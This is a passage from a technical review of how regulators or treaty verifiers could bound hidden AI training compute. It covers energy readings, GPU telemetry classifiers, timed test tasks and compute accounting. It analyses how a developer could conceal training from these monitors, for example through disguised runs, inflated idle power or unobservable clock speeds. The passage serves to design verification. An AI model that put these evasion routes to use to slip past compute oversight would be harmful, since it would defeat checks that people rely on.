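Over the whole experiment, energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A reading of 100 joules could therefore mean 5 × 10¹² operations or 1.3 × 10¹⁴, a factor of 25. If the verifier knows that the job used 16-bit numbers, the range shrinks to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, and the same 100 joules means between 4.6 × 10¹³ and 9.1 × 10¹³ operations. A more accurate meter wouldn't remove this factor of two, because it comes from the chip.

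### An energy limit and a capacity limit

The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could explain. The highest such reading occurs when the declared operations and the idle chip both use as much energy as they plausibly can. If they actually use as little as they can, the difference is energy that could pay for undeclared work:

undeclared operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × C_dec + ΔE₀) ÷ r_extra.

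- C_dec is the number of declared operations.
- r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation.
- ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible energy for everything other than computation.
- r_extra is the least energy that one additional, undeclared operation can take.

It helps to express everything as a share of C_max, the number of operations the chip could perform at full speed in the declared format during the same period. If h is the declared work's share of that capacity, the energy limit becomes

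s × h + b, where s = (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_extra and b = ΔE₀ ÷ (r_extra × C_max).

The undeclared work must also fit on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the undeclared work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity limit is

(1 − h) × γ.

The bound, β, is whichever limit is smaller:

β(h) = min[s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ].

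More declared work raises the energy limit because there is more energy whose use the verifier can't pin down. It also leaves less time for anything else, so the capacity limit falls. A chip that spends the whole period on declared work at full speed has no room for undeclared work, however uncertain its energy use. The worst case for the verifier is where the two limits meet:

h* = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ) and β* = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ).

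### The result for one chip

For declared 16-bit work, r_low and r_high are 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. Both are averages that include some of the power the chip would draw anyway, but this largely cancels out because the bound uses only the difference between them.

An additional operation adds only its own energy, so its energy use has to be estimated differently. Kimpson and colleagues therefore took 10-second periods with a fixed amount of 16-bit work, added increasing amounts of other arithmetic, and measured how much the energy rose. Of the operations they added, 8-bit operations on zeros used the least energy, at 0.53 picojoules each. The study uses 0.51, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, which makes the bound slightly more cautious.

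The A100 study took 25 readings of idle power in five states, including with no program loaded and just after heavy computation. The readings ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. Allowing for a 5% meter error widens the range to 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a difference of 41.2 watts.

NVIDIA lists peak rates of 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, so γ is 2. The other values follow:

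s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 × 10¹² per second) ≈ 0.26

h* = (2 − 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 0.42

β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16.

The same result can be expressed in watts. At 42% of its 16-bit peak, the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations per second. An uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation amounts to 143 watts, and the idle range adds another 41. Those 184 watts could power 361 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 1.16 times the 16-bit peak. The remaining 58% of the chip's time is just enough to perform them.

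So the verifier can't rule out undeclared work slightly larger than the chip's full capacity over the period, measured in the declared 16-bit format. The undeclared work can exceed that capacity because it may consist of 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast. It could be about 2.75 times as large as the declared work, which uses only 42% of capacity.

A utilisation of 42% is ordinary for training. Across the usual range of 20% to 60%, the formula gives a bound of at least 0.69, so a verifier can't dismiss the worst case as an unusual way to run a chip.

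As an illustration, if 10,000 A100s each behaved like this one for 30 days, a developer that declared 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations could have run up to 9.4 × 10²⁴ more. The total of about 1.3 × 10²⁵ would exceed the EU threshold, although the declared figure is only about a third of that threshold.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes the worst values for energy per declared operation, idle power and energy per undeclared operation, and Kimpson and colleagues don't show that a real chip can reach all three at once. It also uses NVIDIA's published peak rates. In the team's own runs, 8-bit work was only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work, and using those rates would make the bound 0.91.

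They also demonstrated on an A100 that undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity can go unnoticed by this check. The worst case under the study's assumptions therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times the chip's capacity. Even the lower figure is nearly as much as the 42% of capacity that an ordinary training run might use. (The V100 estimator's worst underestimate was also 41%, but that was a share of the run's operations, and the match is a coincidence.)

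### The case against a fixed idle baseline

The Jetson and V100 estimators both subtract idle power measured beforehand. In *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, this baseline was 642 milliwatts, the median over 90 seconds with nothing running. *FLOP Around and Find Out* describes the same step for the V100s. This subtraction is reasonable when nobody has a motive to change the baseline.

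A developer that wants to hide work has a motive to inflate the chip's idle power, which it controls, so Kimpson and colleagues do not subtract a fixed value. If the verifier subtracts 96.2 watts and the chip's real overhead is 62.9 watts, the estimate omits 33.3 watts of real consumption. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that could power 65 trillion operations per second, about a fifth of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Subtracting too little would hurt an honest developer, because power used by fans and lost to leakage would be counted as computation.

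More careful laboratory measurements can establish how wide the range of idle power is, but the developer can still choose a value within that range while the job runs. To narrow that range, the verifier would need a trustworthy on-site reading of the idle state, or a good reason to rule out some of the states.

This affects any residual estimate that starts from energy. When the verifier subtracts the background load from a cluster's total, the idle part of the background has to be a range, so the result is a range too. Suppose a cluster's A100s average 300 watts and training accounts for 30% of that, or 90 watts. An idle range of 41.2 watts is then almost half of training's share. Any error in the estimate for inference and other jobs adds to this uncertainty.

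A verifier who wants an upper limit on the training run's computation should subtract only the lowest idle power that the chips could have drawn. The reason is the same as for subtracting only confirmed background load, and so is the drawback for honest developers.

### How further knowledge lowers the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then give the verifier more knowledge, one step at a time. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column shows the possible undeclared work as a percentage of the declared work, calculated with their formula for a chip at 42% declared utilisation.

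| Condition added | Input that changes | Worst-case bound (share of capacity) | Undeclared work relative to declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier checks the declared number format | Energy per declared operation ranges from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 1.16 | 275% |
| The verifier re-executes the declared work and knows the clock speed | That range shrinks to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 71% |
| Undeclared work matches one of two transformer configurations | Energy per undeclared operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 14% |
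| The chip stays loaded throughout the period | Idle range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | 11% |

Even the 1.16 in the top row holds only if the verifier can confirm, by some means other than the power meter, that the declared work ran in 16-bit arithmetic. Without that confirmation, energy per declared operation could be anywhere between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules.

In re-execution, the verifier runs the declared work again on its own hardware to learn how much energy that work takes with the developer's actual data. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's hardware differs from the developer's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, based on measurements that agreed to within 2% to 3% on three other A100s, but they didn't compare different types of chip. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

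The larger problem is that the developer's chips may have run at a different clock speed and voltage from the verifier's, and re-execution measures only the energy the work takes at the verifier's settings. If the verifier can't observe the developer's clock speed, energy per operation is again uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, and the bound stays near 1. Re-execution is then barely better than checking the number format.

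The study mentions three ways to close this gap: the chip could report its clock speed in a form the verifier can trust, the facility could lock the clocks, or an antenna near the rack could pick up the clock's radio emissions. None is ready for use. In a later paper, Kimpson writes that the bound "tightens sharply" once the verifier can re-run the declared work. That is true only if the verifier also knows the clock speed, so 0.34 and the lower figures don't yet apply in practice.

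**Restricting the undeclared work.** The assumed energy of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, to 8-bit arithmetic and ran it on real text. Each additional operation took 2.54 picojoules in one of the two configurations they tried and 3.21 in the other. Using 2.53 picojoules, the lower end of the uncertainty range for the first configuration, gives a bound of 0.071.

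This step reduces the bound by almost a factor of five, but it is the hardest to justify. The paper states that useful work might use less energy per operation than its two examples, and running a trained layer on text is closer to inference than to training. If some useful job took 1 picojoule per operation, the formula would give 0.18. To rely on 0.071, a verifier has to show that no job using less energy per operation would be worth hiding.

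**Idle power.** The lowest idle reading came from a card with no program loaded. A chip running declared work can't be in that state, so the verifier can drop those readings. This narrows the idle range to 31.3 watts and lowers the bound to 0.059. The same restriction lowers the 1.16 at the top of the table only to 1.12, because most of the uncertainty there comes from the declared operations.

In the last row of the table, idle power accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty. A trusted on-site measurement of idle power would leave only the meter's tolerance, about 8.5 watts, and halve the bound to 0.030.

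A verifier might instead assume that the undeclared work uses 16-bit numbers, reasoning that nobody could train a frontier model with 8-bit integers. The bound is then 0.66 with a format check alone, or 0.23 with re-execution at a known clock speed. This assumption can't be combined with the transformer measurements, because those used 8-bit arithmetic. It is also less safe for newer chips such as the H100, which support 8-bit floating-point numbers as well as integers.

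### Average error and worst case

The Jetson and V100 tests, with typical errors of 4.5% and 10.4%, measured how far off an estimate usually is for honest jobs similar to the ones used for calibration. Kimpson and colleagues ask how much undeclared work could fit the power reading if the developer chose everything the verifier can't see. Their worst-case bound of 1.16 is therefore compatible with the smaller typical errors.

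The cooperative tests held most of those choices nearly constant. Each used a single number format, the same hardware and random tokens throughout. Nobody changed the idle power to mislead the estimator. Under these conditions, energy per operation can't vary much.

The A100 measurements also suggest why honest jobs would use similar amounts of energy for the same amount of computation. In a separate test with 16-bit numbers, Kimpson and colleagues varied only the values in the matrices. Values drawn from a bell curve, as a stand-in for those in a real model, used about as much energy as a pattern designed to flip as many bits as possible. Zeros used a little over half as much. Honest training would therefore tend to use energy near the top of the range, so a typical estimate would be fairly accurate even though the range is wide.

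The two approaches also have different consequences for honest developers. The bound assumes that the verifier raises no alarm if honest work could explain the reading. An honest developer should therefore never trigger one if the measured ranges are right, but a lot of undeclared work can also go undetected. A verifier who investigated every declaration more than 10% away from a V100-style estimate would detect smaller discrepancies, but would also investigate about half of all honest developers.

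The average error is more informative for a regulator deciding which developers to ask for more documents, since a false alarm leads only to some extra paperwork. In a treaty between rival states, each side has to assume that the other may choose whatever conditions favour it, so the worst case matters more, and quoting the 10% average error as the verification system's accuracy would be a serious mistake.

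### From one A100 to a data centre

All the measurements come from one GPU model, using one driver on one cluster. The formula applies to other chips, but its inputs would have to be measured again for each one.

The bound of 1.16 may be too low in one respect, because the study assumes that the developer can change the clock speed, but it stayed within 3% during the main measurements. If the assumed voltage factor of 1.5 widened the range of energy per declared operation equally at both ends, the bound would rise to about 1.4. It would rise further if a lower voltage also reduced the energy per undeclared operation.

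The energy readings came from a counter on the chip rather than an outside meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so Kimpson and colleagues used the 5% tolerance documented for much older GPUs. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that NVIDIA's standard power reading covers only 25% of the running time on A100 and H100 GPUs. Nobody has documented whether the energy counter has the same gaps. If it does, the gaps probably matter little here, because the main measurements used steady loads lasting about 1.5 seconds. They would matter more for a job whose power changes quickly.

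A meter on the power feed would not rely on the chip, but it would also record the power used for cooling and lost in the power supply. Both widen the range of power that doesn't go to computation, which raises the bound. Kimpson has since measured current outside the chip by clamping a probe to an H200's power cable. However, the probe doesn't measure voltage and misses the current that the GPU draws through its motherboard slot, so it doesn't provide the total energy needed to calculate the bound.

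The study also has no result for a whole facility, which it leaves as an open problem. A verifier can't just multiply the bound by the number of chips, because the developer decides how to spread the declared work among them and which formats each one uses. One chip might be almost fully occupied while another is nearly idle, and a meter for the building would show only their combined energy.

In their companion paper, Kimpson and colleagues do consider facility-level power, but they use simulated readings and ask whether training took place, not how much. They look for the cycle of computation and communication that repeats about once a second in a large training run. Detecting this cycle may be enough to verify a ban on all training, but if an agreement allows training below a threshold, the verifier also has to know how large the run was. For that, they refer back to total energy, which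 they describe as only a weak limit on the amount of computation.

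## Telling training from other work by GPU telemetry and test tasks

Even a perfect total for a shared cluster doesn't show how much of the work was training. Subtraction finds that share by measuring everything else. A verifier could instead identify training directly by deciding whether each GPU was training in each short period, then add up the training GPU-hours and put them into the hardware-based formula. If 20,000 of the example cluster's 100,000 GPUs train for 30 days at 40% utilisation, they perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of what the whole cluster could do in that time at that utilisation. Seferis and Fist's proposal for detecting split runs also depends on telling training from other work.

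### Recognising training from nine readings

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a GPU's standard telemetry is enough to tell training from other work. NVIDIA's GPUs report how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the rest of the machine. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. Of these, 867 runs were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle periods.

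A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, labelled each 30-second window of the recordings as training or not. It used 166 statistics per window, such as the average power and how closely the power repeated itself after a few seconds. On runs it had not been trained on, 98.2% of its labels were correct. It correctly labelled 98.9% of the training windows (recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (false-positive rate). Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy.

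Training on a text takes about three times as much energy as only reading it, because training adds a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari stress this physical difference, which no developer can remove. But a monitor can't observe it directly, because the readings don't show how many tokens the GPU processed. An inference server could use the same energy as a training run by processing three times as many tokens.

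The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic doesn't reliably distinguish training from other work either. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Reading a prompt, the first stage of answering a query, matched training almost exactly.

The classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time. Training repeats nearly the same step thousands of times, so its power draw has a regular rhythm, and its memory use tends to climb at the start and then level off. Inference activity depends on when requests arrive, so the classifier also uses idle time and how often the GPU switches between busy and quiet. In the version built for practical use, one forest classifies the work as AI or not, and a second separates training from inference. The second forest ignores absolute levels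 of power and memory so that it doesn't just learn which chips are large.

A faster sensor can detect brief power changes that are specific to training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. Training stood out most clearly during the optimiser update, when the program applies the calculated changes to the model's parameters. Inference has no such step. The chip's power dips briefly during the update, probably because memory speed limits the step and the chip does little arithmetic. Telemetry that arrives once a second would often miss this dip. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

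### New chips, new jobs and disguised jobs

A regulator would want to use one classifier everywhere, including on chips that were not available when it was built. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld all the data from one GPU model at a time, the classifier was 100% accurate on eight of the nine withheld models and at least 99.4% accurate on the B200. These results are better than the overall 98.2%, even though the test should be harder, probably because many of the same jobs also ran on other GPUs and so were still in the training data. When they instead withheld one kind of ordinary job at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6%, which is the more useful figure for a cluster running unfamiliar software.

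Accuracy also depends on the chips used to fit the classifier. A classifier fitted to a single data-centre GPU was still more than 90% accurate on other data-centre GPUs, but one fitted to a consumer GPU often fell below 50%. All the chips came from NVIDIA, so the results don't show how well the method works on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The largest machine tested had eight GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari disguised 421 of the training runs, almost half, as something else. The classifier's average accuracy was 95.2% against disguises absent from its training data, or 92.2% when the average included disguises designed with knowledge of its inner workings. On the hardest of these, it recognised only 43% to 87% of the training. It recognised a disguise every time once its training data included examples of it, so the risk comes from disguises that nobody has recorded yet.

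Disguised training was easier to catch when it ran on several GPUs, at 99.6% or more, which is encouraging because large runs need many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to traffic between GPUs over NVLink. However, none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have detected it indirectly, for example through its effect on power.

### From labels to a compute total

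Even with 98.2% accuracy, the classifier's count of training GPUs can be far off when little of the cluster is training. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 GPUs are training. The classifier recognises 98.9% of them, or 19,780, but also mistakes 3.06% of the other 80,000 for training, which adds 2,448. The verifier therefore counts about 22,200 training GPUs, 11% too many.

If only 2,000 GPUs are training, the classifier correctly flags 1,978 of them and wrongly flags 2,999 others. Its count is about 5,000, two and a half times the true number.

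The table repeats this for other shares. The last column assumes that every GPU labelled as training ran at 40% utilisation for 30 days.

| GPUs really training | GPUs counted | Error in the count | Compute attributed to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,060 | All false | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2,000 | 4,977 | +149% | 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 20,000 | 22,228 | +11% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 74,000 | 73,982 | About 0% | 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
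| 100,000 | 98,900 | −1% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The errors cancel when about 74% of the GPUs are training. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 62% of the runs were training, so a raw count would have looked quite accurate. Training would be a much smaller share of the work on a cluster that mainly serves users.

If the verifier knows the error rates, it can correct the count. Let p be the true share of GPUs that are training, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share the classifier labels as training is

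q = r × p + f × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f).

For a count of 22,228, q is 0.222, and the formula gives (0.222 − 0.031) ÷ (0.989 − 0.031), or 20%. For a count of 4,977, it gives 2%, and both results match the true shares.

A month contains 86,400 windows of 30 seconds for each GPU, or 8.6 billion for the cluster, so independent errors would average out almost completely. The accuracy of the corrected figure therefore depends on whether r and f are right for this cluster. The classifier outputs a probability, so r and f also depend on the cut-off for counting a window as training. A regulator looking for hidden training could lower the cut-off to catch more of it, but would also get more false positives. The correction must use the values of r and f for the chosen cut-off.

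Even a correct count gives only GPU-hours. To convert these to operations, the verifier still has to find the utilisation of the GPUs that were training, perhaps from their power draw. GPUs that switch between jobs cause another error. Kimpson counts a five-second window as training if it contains at least one complete training step, even if the GPU spent the rest of the window on something else, so adding up such windows would overstate the training time.

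### When the error rates do not hold

The 3.06% is an average over a particular collection of jobs. A real cluster might devote 80,000 GPUs to one inference service, which the classifier could get right or wrong nearly every time. If it is usually wrong, averaging 86,400 classifications won't remove the error, because they repeat the same mistake.

Kimpson found an example of this when he tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, one of which had also learned from disguised training. He ran both on his own recordings from an H200 processing prompts. One version labelled 2.4% of the windows as training and the other labelled 100%. A verifier could not have predicted from the versions' designs which result each would give. If the 80,000 inference GPUs spent a quarter of their time on prompts, one version would add the equivalent of 480 GPUs to the training count and the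 other would add 20,000.

Prompt processing is a large part of serving users, but Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once among the workloads they did not test. Their false-positive rate is therefore least certain for the work most likely to share a cluster with training.

A small change in the false-positive rate matters most when little of the cluster is training. Suppose the real rate is 5% but the verifier corrects for 3.06%. If 20,000 GPUs are training, the corrected count is about 21,600, which is 8% too high, but if 2,000 are training, it is about 4,000, twice the true number. If the real rate is 1% instead, the corrected count for those 2,000 GPUs is slightly below zero.

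Disguising training lowers the classifier's recall. If the classifier recognises only 43% of the work on 20,000 training GPUs, it counts about 11,000 GPUs as training, and the usual correction reduces that to 8,300.

A verifier who can't rule out such a disguise should report a range. If the false-positive rate could be anything from 0% to 5% and the recall anything from 43% to 100%, a count of 22,228 would be compatible with 18,100 to 51,700 training GPUs, or 1.9 × 10²⁵ to 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That whole range is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the verifier could still conclude that the cluster's total training exceeded the threshold, though not that a single model's did. A count of 4,977 would be compatible with a range from no training to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes the threshold.

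It is better to measure the error rates on the cluster itself, by running known training and inference jobs there and checking whether they are labelled correctly. The known jobs have to resemble the real ones and cover more than one day. In an exploratory check by Kimpson, a model of normal activity built from a few minutes of inference flagged as unfamiliar 29% of the same kind of inference run on other days. The developer would also have to let the verifier choose or witness the jobs, since the developer's choice of jobs would affect the measured rates.

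### Learning from one kind of work

A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's needs examples of both training and other work. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 study on a single GPU, used only examples of training. It modelled how power changes over time while Llama language models train, and measured how far other jobs were from that pattern. Training runs of Qwen, another model family, were close to it, and inference was further away. This supports the idea that training has a recognisable pattern of power use.

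But training a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was also far from the pattern, and BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary. The method therefore seems to recognise familiar kinds of training, and the verifier has to decide how far a workload can be from the pattern and still count. A strict limit leaves unusual training out of the total, while a loose one may let inference in.

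Kimpson's current monitor instead learns only the declared work and flags everything else. In his tests, it flagged 0.6% of windows in which the GPU was generating text as declared, and it was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Adding up its alarms would give the time spent on undeclared work of any kind, which is not the same as training time.

### When the verifier cannot trust the readings

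Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if nobody can falsify the readings. That requires a trustworthy path from the chip's sensors, a signed channel to the verifier, and protection for the monitoring software. This may be realistic when a customer rents GPUs, because the cloud provider controls the machine. Chen, Qian and colleagues point out in *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry* (2025) that a provider can read the hardware even when virtualisation hides the customer's software. Their tool collects about 150 kinds of readings and uses less than 1.5% of the processor's time, though it looks for faults rather than training.

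A developer's own cluster would need tamper-resistant chips, though an outside meter can check one of the nine telemetry readings, the GPU's power draw. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a metered socket and found that wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported during undisguised jobs.

Instruments outside the chip can also replace the telemetry, but they have limits on a shared cluster. In simulations of a whole data centre, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The training run accounted for 90% of the computing equipment's peak power. A run on a fifth of the GPUs would produce a much weaker signal.

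### Timed test tasks

Another approach is to give the GPU a test task and time the answer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents such tests for cases in which the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the machine around it. Each task includes a fresh random number, so the GPU can't prepare the answer in advance. The verifier checks whether the answer is right and how long it took. The answer takes longer if other work is competing for the GPU.

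They tried four kinds of task:

| Task | What the GPU does | What slows the answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Tries inputs until a scrambling function gives a small enough number | Competition for memory and general-purpose cores | Steady use of power and memory |
| Repeated squaring | Squares a large number again and again, each time starting from the last result | Competition for general-purpose cores | Steady use of power and memory |
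| Matrix multiplication | Multiplies large random matrices until a result meets a condition | Competition for tensor cores, the units that do most AI arithmetic | High power and memory use |
| Memory check | Combines a random number with data stored throughout its memory | Moving the stored data elsewhere | A large block of reserved memory |

Matrix multiplication is the most relevant test task for training compute because it accounts for over 90% of the operations in large language models. The verifier can check the answer without repeating the work by multiplying both the original matrices and the claimed result by a random vector and comparing the results. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, one multiplication takes 7 × 10¹³ operations, while five rounds of checking take about 3 × 10¹⁰. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five rounds.

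Suppose a GPU solves matrix tasks in an average of 10 seconds when otherwise idle, and in 16 seconds during a test. During the test it is working on them at about 62% of its full speed, so roughly 38% of its capacity is going to something else. This estimate is approximate because two jobs on one GPU don't always share it evenly.

The verifier also needs many answers to matrix or hash puzzles, because the time to solve each one depends partly on luck. An average solving time over 20 solutions has a typical error of about 22%, which falls to 10% with 100 solutions. Repeated squaring takes a nearly fixed time, so it needs fewer repetitions.

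The tests did respond to other work. On an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre GPU, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters slowed the hash puzzle moderately, and one with 7 billion slowed it more. Larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix task on an H100. For the memory check, Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the machine's main memory instead. A language model with 72 billion parameters did not fit beside the data and pushed part of it out of the GPU's memory, which caused a detectable delay.

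The overhead depends on whether the tests run continuously. Continuous puzzles competed with the GPU's normal work, raising power use and noticeably reducing the number of tokens a language model could process. The memory check ran at random moments within a two-minute range and had a negligible effect on speed. But on an 80-gigabyte H100, the memory it reserves would leave only 20 gigabytes for everything else, too little for many large models.

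Test tasks also add to the computation that the verifier is trying to measure. If matrix tasks took up 5% of the 100,000-GPU cluster's peak capacity for 30 days, they would add 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU threshold. The verifier can subtract this amount because it set the tasks, but it is a lot of computation to use for a check.

The larger limitation is that the speed of an answer shows how busy a chip is, but not what work it is doing. Every competing job in the experiments was language-model inference, so there is no evidence that the tests can distinguish inference from training, which relies on the same matrix arithmetic. Monfared and colleagues give no false-positive or false-negative rates, and they leave the threshold for a suspiciously slow answer to later work. A correct answer also doesn't prove which chip produced it. They propose identifying the GPU model from tiny rounding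 differences, but this would not distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

Test tasks are most promising for checking chips that a developer declares idle. If such a GPU completes matrix tasks at full speed whenever the verifier sends them, it can't be doing much training at those moments. A GPU declared busy with inference would be expected to complete the tasks slowly even if the declaration is honest.

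### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful. While a model generates attempts at a task, the GPU runs the same token-by-token forward passes as when the model answers a user. A classifier that labels this work as inference correctly describes what the GPU is doing, but the operations still belong in the declared training compute.

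Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for 57% of the operations if the model trains on only one attempt in four. A classifier that perfectly separated generating tokens from training on them would then miss more than half of the training compute.

Even after labelling the generating GPUs as training, the verifier needs a separate utilisation figure for generation, which usually runs at much lower utilisation than the updates. Suppose the phase uses 10²⁵ FLOP in total, with 57% spent on generation at 10% utilisation and 43% on updates at 40%. A verifier who identified every GPU involved but assumed 40% utilisation throughout would get 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while counting only the updates would give 0.43 × 10²⁵.

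These experiments offer little help in identifying reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs cover supervised training, training spread over several GPUs, fine-tuning and disguised jobs, with no category for reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three ways of training a model directly on data. Generating synthetic training data is also hard to classify, since it is ordinary inference until someone trains on the results.

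Unlike an inference service, these GPUs send their attempts to the GPUs that update the model, and those GPUs regularly send back new parameters. Telemetry can show how much data enters and leaves a GPU, but not where it comes from or where it goes.

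## Accounting for all chip time in a data centre

A verifier usually knows about a cluster's other work only from the developer's account. In an agreement between rival states, that account may itself be false. Under proposals for such agreements, the developer would therefore have to show what all of its chips were doing, and the verifier would calculate how large a secret training run could fit into the unexplained chip time. This is usually called compute accounting.

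In Scher and Thiergart's version, the data centre's operator keeps a register of its chips' work, lets the verifier check it, and argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues describe the method as comparing the compute the chips supplied with the compute the verified work used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the method to compute thresholds. A developer could prove that it trained no model above a given number of FLOP by showing that its verified workloads account for the full capacity of its data centres, and that none of them contributed to such a model.

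Baker and colleagues prefer to account for AI chips because the chips have few other uses and fill large buildings, while datasets and algorithms take up much less physical space.

### What would fit in the remainder

Evidence about a chip can be positive, showing what it did, or negative, showing what it could not have done. For example, a verifier gets positive evidence by rerunning a sample of the declared inference and getting the same answers. One example of negative evidence is that the chip's links to the rest of the cluster are too slow for it to have taken part in a large training run.

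Suppose the verifier has both kinds of evidence for the example cluster of 100,000 H100s, which performs 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days.

| Share of the cluster's operations | Evidence | Operations in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Samples of declared inference match when rerun | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 25% | Links are too slow for large-scale training | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 15% | None | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

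The developer has accounted for 85% of the operations, but the remaining 15% could include a training run one and a half times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To rule out a run that reaches the threshold, the developer would have to account for more than 90%. If a secret run could last three months, the developer would have to account for about 97%, because the unexplained operations add up from month to month.

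The estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP also assumes that the unaccounted-for GPUs ran at 40% utilisation, like the rest. If the verifier knows only that 15,000 GPUs are unaccounted for, it should assume the highest plausible utilisation. At 60%, they could have performed 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Baker and colleagues, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, all rely on some form of re-execution. The procedure has four steps:

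1. The developer records each piece of work. For inference, the record contains the model, the prompt, the answer and the settings. For training, it contains the data, the code and regular saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. The developer keeps the records but gives the verifier a hash of each one, a short code that doesn't reveal the data but would change if the data changed.
2. Once it has the hashes, the verifier selects records at random.
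3. The developer enters the selected records into a computer that both sides trust. The computer checks them against the hashes and runs the work again. For training, it reruns only the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The computer compares the new result with the recorded one and tells the verifier whether they match.

The developer has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check. In *A system overview*, the developer fails the check if a record is missing or doesn't fit its hash. A result that doesn't match leads to an investigation instead, since a technical fault could also be the cause.

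A fairly small sample is enough. If 1% of the declared work is false, the chance that 300 random samples include at least one false record is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, but the verifier has to select records with probability proportional to their declared compute. Otherwise it could miss a few very large false entries among millions of small ones. If all 300 samples match, the verifier can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP, is false. That is small compared with the 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for which it has no evidence.

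The trusted computer is harder to provide because it needs the developer's code and model, which Scher and Thiergart think a government might one day guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". *A system overview* tries to avoid needing shared trust by placing at least three sets of machines inside the developer's data centre. The developer, the verifier and a third party each trust one set, and a result leaves the building only if all of them agree.

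Even a perfect match shows only that the declared computation leads to the declared result. The verifier also needs reason to believe that the developer couldn't have produced the same record with less computation. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the model's initial parameters and the order of its data to be verifiably random, and checking whether each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used to train it. These safeguards have had only limited testing. In reinforcement learning, the data order also can't be fixed in advance, because the model generates its own data as it trains.

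Compute accounting is another safeguard against fabricated records, because a developer with little unexplained compute has little with which to fabricate them. But this argument is partly circular, because the verifier relies on those same records to conclude that the developer has little unexplained compute.

### When the results differ slightly

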